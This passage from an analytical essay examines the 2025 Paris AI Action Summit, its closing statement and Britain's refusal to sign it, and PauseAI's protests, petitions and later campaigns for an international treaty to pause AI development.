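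Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was not speaking for PauseAI, gave a better reply in his article for RUSI. He wrote that the United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and other bodies were already working on the wider social questions, and that Bletchley Park complemented them by concentrating on advanced AI and extreme risks. On this view, Paris moved time from a subject with few other forums to subjects that already had many. The hosts could answer that the many forums had not produced results. Nocetti told the deputies that there were already more than 300 initiatives on governing AI, and that France hoped to break the deadlock.

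The two sets of concerns could also have supported each other. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, suggested before the summit that countries receiving help with AI might commit to good safety practices in return.

### What restraint would cost

The French commission estimated that AI would raise France's annual growth by about 0.8 percentage points if it increased productivity as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, and by 1.3 points if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. Compounded over ten years, the extra growth would make the economy roughly 8 to 14 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. The commission put the gain at between €250 billion and €420 billion by 2034. Aghion warned the parliamentarians that countries which had stayed out of earlier technological revolutions had declined economically and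 come under the domination of others.

These figures support adopting AI, but they are a weaker argument against a pause. The commission's evidence concerned tools already in use, and included two studies in which ChatGPT made consultants, managers and other highly qualified staff 25 to 35 per cent more productive. PauseAI's plan would have left such tools available. A pause would mainly threaten the further gains from AI that makes discoveries itself, which the commission said were impossible to quantify. Aghion's warning applies to a country that stops alone. The protesters wanted a treaty so that no country would have to, and how well that answers his warning depends on how well the treaty is enforced.

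Vance argued against regulation on 11 February, the summit's second day. According to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* includes his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But he also said that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

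Vance also used the speech to attack Europe (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). His examples of harmful regulation were the EU's Digital Services Act, which he accused of encouraging censorship, and its data protection law, which he said put small companies off the European market. Neither law limits the training of powerful models, so even if he was right about both, they are little evidence of how much harm a pause would do.

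Vance's argument about large companies is more relevant to the protesters. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A ban on training the most powerful models would hit the biggest developers first, so it is unlikely to be a scheme to protect them. However, PauseAI also wanted permits for training much smaller models, and a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a new one. Tasioulas and his co-authors doubted Vance's sincerity because the Trump administration seemed to be retreating from strict competition policy.

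The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, companies may build and sell new technology without first proving it safe, and governments deal with harms as they appear. This has worked well for many products, because people can repair most damage and learn from it. The protesters object that nobody could repair an extinction. The approach is therefore persuasive for harms that people can repair, but much less so for engineered weapons or loss of control.

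### Was safety missing from Paris?

The summit still covered safety. Trustworthy AI was one of its five official themes, and Bouverot had said in 2024 that she wanted to continue the work on testing with the network of safety institutes, though without new voluntary commitments. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of them about losing control of advanced AI, and reported that Bengio attended several of them. China used the occasion to announce its own counterpart to the safety institutes.

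Safety had little place in the main programme. Sessions on the five themes ran at the same time, so nobody could attend them all. The agenda did not mention AI escaping human control. When Bouverot outlined the summit to the deputies, neither of her two initiatives concerned safety. CSIS found that leaders played down safety in their speeches. Companies that had written the safety frameworks promised in Seoul used the summit to show new products.

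Macron and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke mostly about growth. Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI. Von der Leyen presented a European total of €200 billion, three quarters of it pledged by private companies. When Macron described a European model of AI, he spoke of intellectual property, creativity and child protection. CSIS noted that he had left out fundamental rights and trustworthiness as well as safety, all of which had been central to EU policy since 2020.

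PauseAI's complaint about the time given to safety was accurate for the main stage, but concern for present harms was not the main reason safety was pushed aside. The causes the hosts had promised to promote also came far behind investment. The public interest foundation's planned €2.5 billion was about 2 per cent of the investment Macron announced.

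## The summit's outcome and how activists reacted

The Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025 without a treaty, a limit on training AI systems or a plan to negotiate either. Britain and the United States refused to sign its closing statement, and the British government's reasons partly resembled the protesters' complaints. PauseAI appears to have published nothing about the outcome at the time. It gave its clearest verdict on the summit a year later, in a petition to the British government.

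### What the statement contains

The official text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists the same six priorities as the leaked draft. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to two United Nations projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

The words "safe" and "safety" occur six times, mostly in lists or general remarks. "Safe" appears twice in a string of adjectives with "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy". Safety is also one of the subjects for a "global reflection", along with gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

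The final text left out everything the leaked draft had omitted, including loss of control, weapons and the Seoul risk thresholds. It also had no reference to extinction or the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the final text identical to the draft, which is a slight overstatement.

Counts of the signatories differ. The Canadian government's copy of the list has 60: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* called all 60 "countries". Computer Weekly, a British trade magazine, reported 61 countries, while CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs". HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories. Treating the two blocs as countries explains some of the confusion, but not the totals above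 60. More governments probably signed after the Canadian government copied the list.

### How the result compared with the demands

PauseAI's petition to Emmanuel Macron had made the most modest demands, mainly for sessions on treaties and enforcement and for the sharing of best practices. The summit's closing statement is poor evidence of which sessions were held, because it is not a record of the programme. International governance was one of the summit's five themes, so delegates did discuss cooperation, but there is no record of a session on a treaty against catastrophic risks or on a body to enforce one. Companies shared some best practices outside the official programme, in hotels where they presented their safety frameworks.

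On its protest page, PauseAI had asked delegates to make safety the focus of the whole summit and to start planning the enforcement bodies. The closest things to such bodies in the summit's statement are two UN projects, a dialogue and a scientific panel. Neither could make a company or a state obey a rule, because the dialogue is for discussion and the panel assesses evidence. The UN General Assembly had already adopted the Global Digital Compact, which outlined both projects.

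The London protesters had wanted an "AI Pause Treaty", but the summit's statement contained nothing like one. Its signatories wanted to make innovation in AI "thrive". A pause would need both the United States and China, and of the two, only China signed even this much weaker, non-binding text.

### Why Britain refused to sign

The British government told the BBC it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". It added it had signed other agreements at the summit, including on sustainability and cybersecurity.

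The objection about governance resembles PauseAI's concern about who would make and enforce the rules. The objection about security overlaps with the protesters' fear that people will use AI to cause a catastrophe. But in the remarks the BBC reported, the government did not propose a treaty, a pause or an enforcement body, and did not mention losing control of AI. Concern for national security can also lead a government to speed up AI development if it thinks the main danger is a rival having better AI. Joseph Miller had asked Britain to show international leadership on safety. Britain refused to sign a weak text but did not offer other countries a stronger one.

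Observers also doubted these were the real reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that Britain might simply be trying to please President Trump and American investors. Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest." UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

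The evidence does not settle the question. Vagueness is an odd reason to reject a statement that imposes no obligations, which supports the sceptics. But the government soon made security more prominent in its AI policy. On 14 February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

The new name matched the government's stated reason for refusing to sign, but also brought British language closer to Washington's. On *Lawfare Daily*, a podcast on law and national security, Frazier, Givens and colleagues (2025) discussed whether Paris marked a formal turn from AI safety to AI security. Work on weapons and cyberattacks addresses some of PauseAI's fears, but the new name made AI risk sound like a matter of defending the country against hostile people, and PauseAI also fears AI that nobody controls.

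The US government did not immediately explain its own refusal to support the summit's statement. JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation in his speech that day, and Computer Weekly reported that he also criticised cooperation with China. His position was therefore further from the protesters' than the statement was.

### Whether the protest had any influence

There is no known evidence that the London protest changed the statement or Britain's decision, and the dates make an effect on the statement very unlikely. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), all the EU's member states had endorsed the text by 19:09 on 6 February. The protesters met in Parliament Square three days later, on 9 February. Other governments could still have reopened the text, but the version they signed has the same gaps on safety as the draft of 30 January.

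PauseAI's petition opened on 17 January, which gave it more time than the protest to influence the summit, but none of the priorities in the summit's statement reflects the petition's requests.

An effect on Britain's decision is harder to rule out because the date of that decision is not public. The protest could in principle have contributed if ministers decided on 10 or 11 February, but not if they had made up their minds before 9 February. However, about 20 people attended, the only known news report came out after the summit, and no minister is known to have mentioned the protest. The government also had other possible motives, such as its relations with the United States.

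The government's reasons partly overlapped with PauseAI's, but this is weak evidence that PauseAI influenced the decision, since many other people had called the draft vague. Better evidence would be emails or minutes from before the decision in which officials discussed the protest or PauseAI's demands. An account from a minister or adviser would also help, particularly if it explained what the government would otherwise have done. To show an effect on the summit itself, a researcher would need evidence that the organisers added a session because of the petition.

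PauseAI's leaders have not claimed such an effect in their main account of the group's achievements, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, published in mid-2026. Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, wrote it with Maxime Fournes, who had led the Paris protest. They describe protests as a way to show politicians how many people care about AI risk and how serious those people are. By that standard, the Parliament Square protest could have done little in February 2025, because very few people attended.

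### How other critics judged the summit

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". He called the declaration's omission of safety "a recipe for disaster". According to CSIS, many civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after the Bletchley Park summit were extremely disappointed.

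Transformer reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He expected human-level AI by 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030", and thought governments needed to act with more urgency. He had no obvious commercial reason to complain about a summit that celebrated AI, but his company was training the kind of system that PauseAI wanted to stop, and his quoted remarks do not include a call for a pause.

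Encode, a youth-led American campaign group, was "deeply alarmed by the conspicuous erasure of safety risks" from the final agreement and wanted enforceable commitments. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought the summit's tone was out of touch with the speed of AI progress. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report had to note important advances made between its writing in December 2024 and its publication in January 2025. Encode also welcomed Vance's acknowledgement of AI's "enormous upside".

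Transformer itself gave the harshest verdict, accusing Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French companies. It argued that countries left to themselves put narrow interests ahead of collective security, and it called for binding international agreements to replace polite declarations. This is close to PauseAI's argument about the race between countries, though Transformer did not ask for a pause. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* noted a similar argument, made at a scientific conference in Paris around the time of the summit, that a race between China and the United States towards human-level AI would be a "suicide race". On this view, each country has a selfish reason to regulate such systems at home and then to cooperate abroad.

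Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on earlier safety commitments and offered no tools for holding companies to account. But she saw promise in the coalition for sustainable AI and the public interest foundation, if the foundation got enough money and stayed independent. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought these institutions mattered far more than the statement. He had attended many government events that produced only "statements and handshakes and warm words". His argument is a good reason not to judge the summit by its closing text alone, but the new institutions were not meant to address the dangers PauseAI was protesting about.

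### PauseAI's late verdict

PauseAI Global, PauseAI UK and the French group Pause IA have no known statements about the outcome from the days after the summit, though members may have reacted on social media or in newsletters. Fournes spoke at the Bastille on the first day, before governments had issued the statement, and the London report quotes Miller only on what he wanted. A 2026 index of PauseAI's website includes the call to protest but no article on the result. In June 2026 the group's page about summits still listed Paris under "Coming Summits".

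In its petition *The UK Must Lead on AI Safety at Global Summits*, published on 4 February 2026, PauseAI Global wrote, "By the Paris 2025 AI Action Summit, safety was sidelined," and quoted Tegmark's two remarks in support. It saw the change in the summits' names from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", a sequence that leaves out Seoul, as a sign that economic interests were displacing safety.

The petition concerned the AI Impact Summit in Delhi later that month. PauseAI asked the British government to argue publicly for binding "red lines", limits on AI that states could verify and enforce. These would prohibit systems that improve themselves without control, deceive humans or help people make biological weapons. An international body would check compliance, governments would register and supervise large training runs, and states would agree on joint sanctions. The petition was more detailed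 than the 2025 one to Macron but still did not call for a general pause, although it did ask when development must be halted.

The page shows 4,977 signatures, more than four times the 1,141 on the earlier petition. That total includes people outside Britain. The Australian version, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, displays the same number, and PauseAI's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) described the signatures as coming from several countries. The chapters seem to have pooled their counts.

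### From summits to companies and voters

In the year between the Paris and Delhi summits, PauseAI's British campaign concentrated on Google DeepMind. In its call for a protest there on 30 June 2025, PauseAI argued that Google had promised rigorous testing and transparency in Seoul, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the expected safety report. A month after the release, Google published a short document that gave some internal test results but did not mention outside testing. The company later referred to "external testers" without naming them, and would not tell Fortune magazine whether governments had been involved.

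The protesters asked Google to publish a timetable for its safety reports and to name the outside testers for each model. They also wanted it to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, so that it could not delay a report by calling a release experimental. PauseAI said a moratorium remained its ultimate goal. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, told Loubser that Google needed a reminder that people were paying attention "even if the politicians are letting things slide". Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to developing AI safely and was continuing to develop its testing and reporting.

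In August, PauseAI UK followed the protest with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 63 British politicians. In December, some of the MPs who had signed spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that the group had proposed and helped to organise. TIME's article about the letter established that Google had not given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Da Rui and Fournes point out that Google gave it early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The timing does not prove that the letter caused this change, but it is more specific than any change that followed the Parliament Square protest.

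Google's conduct after the Paris summit is enough to explain why PauseAI chose DeepMind as its new target. The call for that protest never mentions Paris, so it gives no sign that the choice was a response to governments' failure there to follow up the promises made in Seoul. The Delhi petition does make the link, presenting Paris as the failure that Britain should help to reverse. The Australian version also has a personal link to the summit through its two organisers, Michael and Peter. Michael began his work with the Melbourne protest against the summit. That inspired Peter, who later founded a chapter in Canberra.

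The Delhi campaign involved twelve national groups and produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. On 23 February 2026 the group demonstrated outside the European Parliament, where it asked the EU to start negotiations for a pause treaty. Five days later, the activists also appealed to companies. Marchers in London asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI called a first step towards binding international regulation.

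Da Rui and Fournes explain this work by what they think politicians need before they will act. They argue that a pause requires public demand, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a ready technical plan, and a movement that can use a sudden crisis. PauseAI works mainly on public demand, political will and readiness for a crisis. Their main example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but asked for more public support. One conversation is weak evidence for a strategy, and a politician may find it easier to ask campaigners for more support than to refuse them. But the argument does point to a weakness of the Paris protests, where activists asked delegates to take on powerful companies without showing that many voters would reward them for it.

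### The treaty demand in December 2026

PauseAI still wants a binding treaty. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an "instrument" for preventing catastrophe and say they would support a better one if it appeared. They reject a pause by one country alone as a long-term answer. PauseAI's plan depends on China, but in mid-2026 the group had no organised presence in Asia.

No treaty to pause AI development exists, but the United States and China now discuss the dangers of AI directly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, and the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under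 human control". That phrase is close to PauseAI's aim, but neither leader is reported to have offered to stop training more powerful systems.
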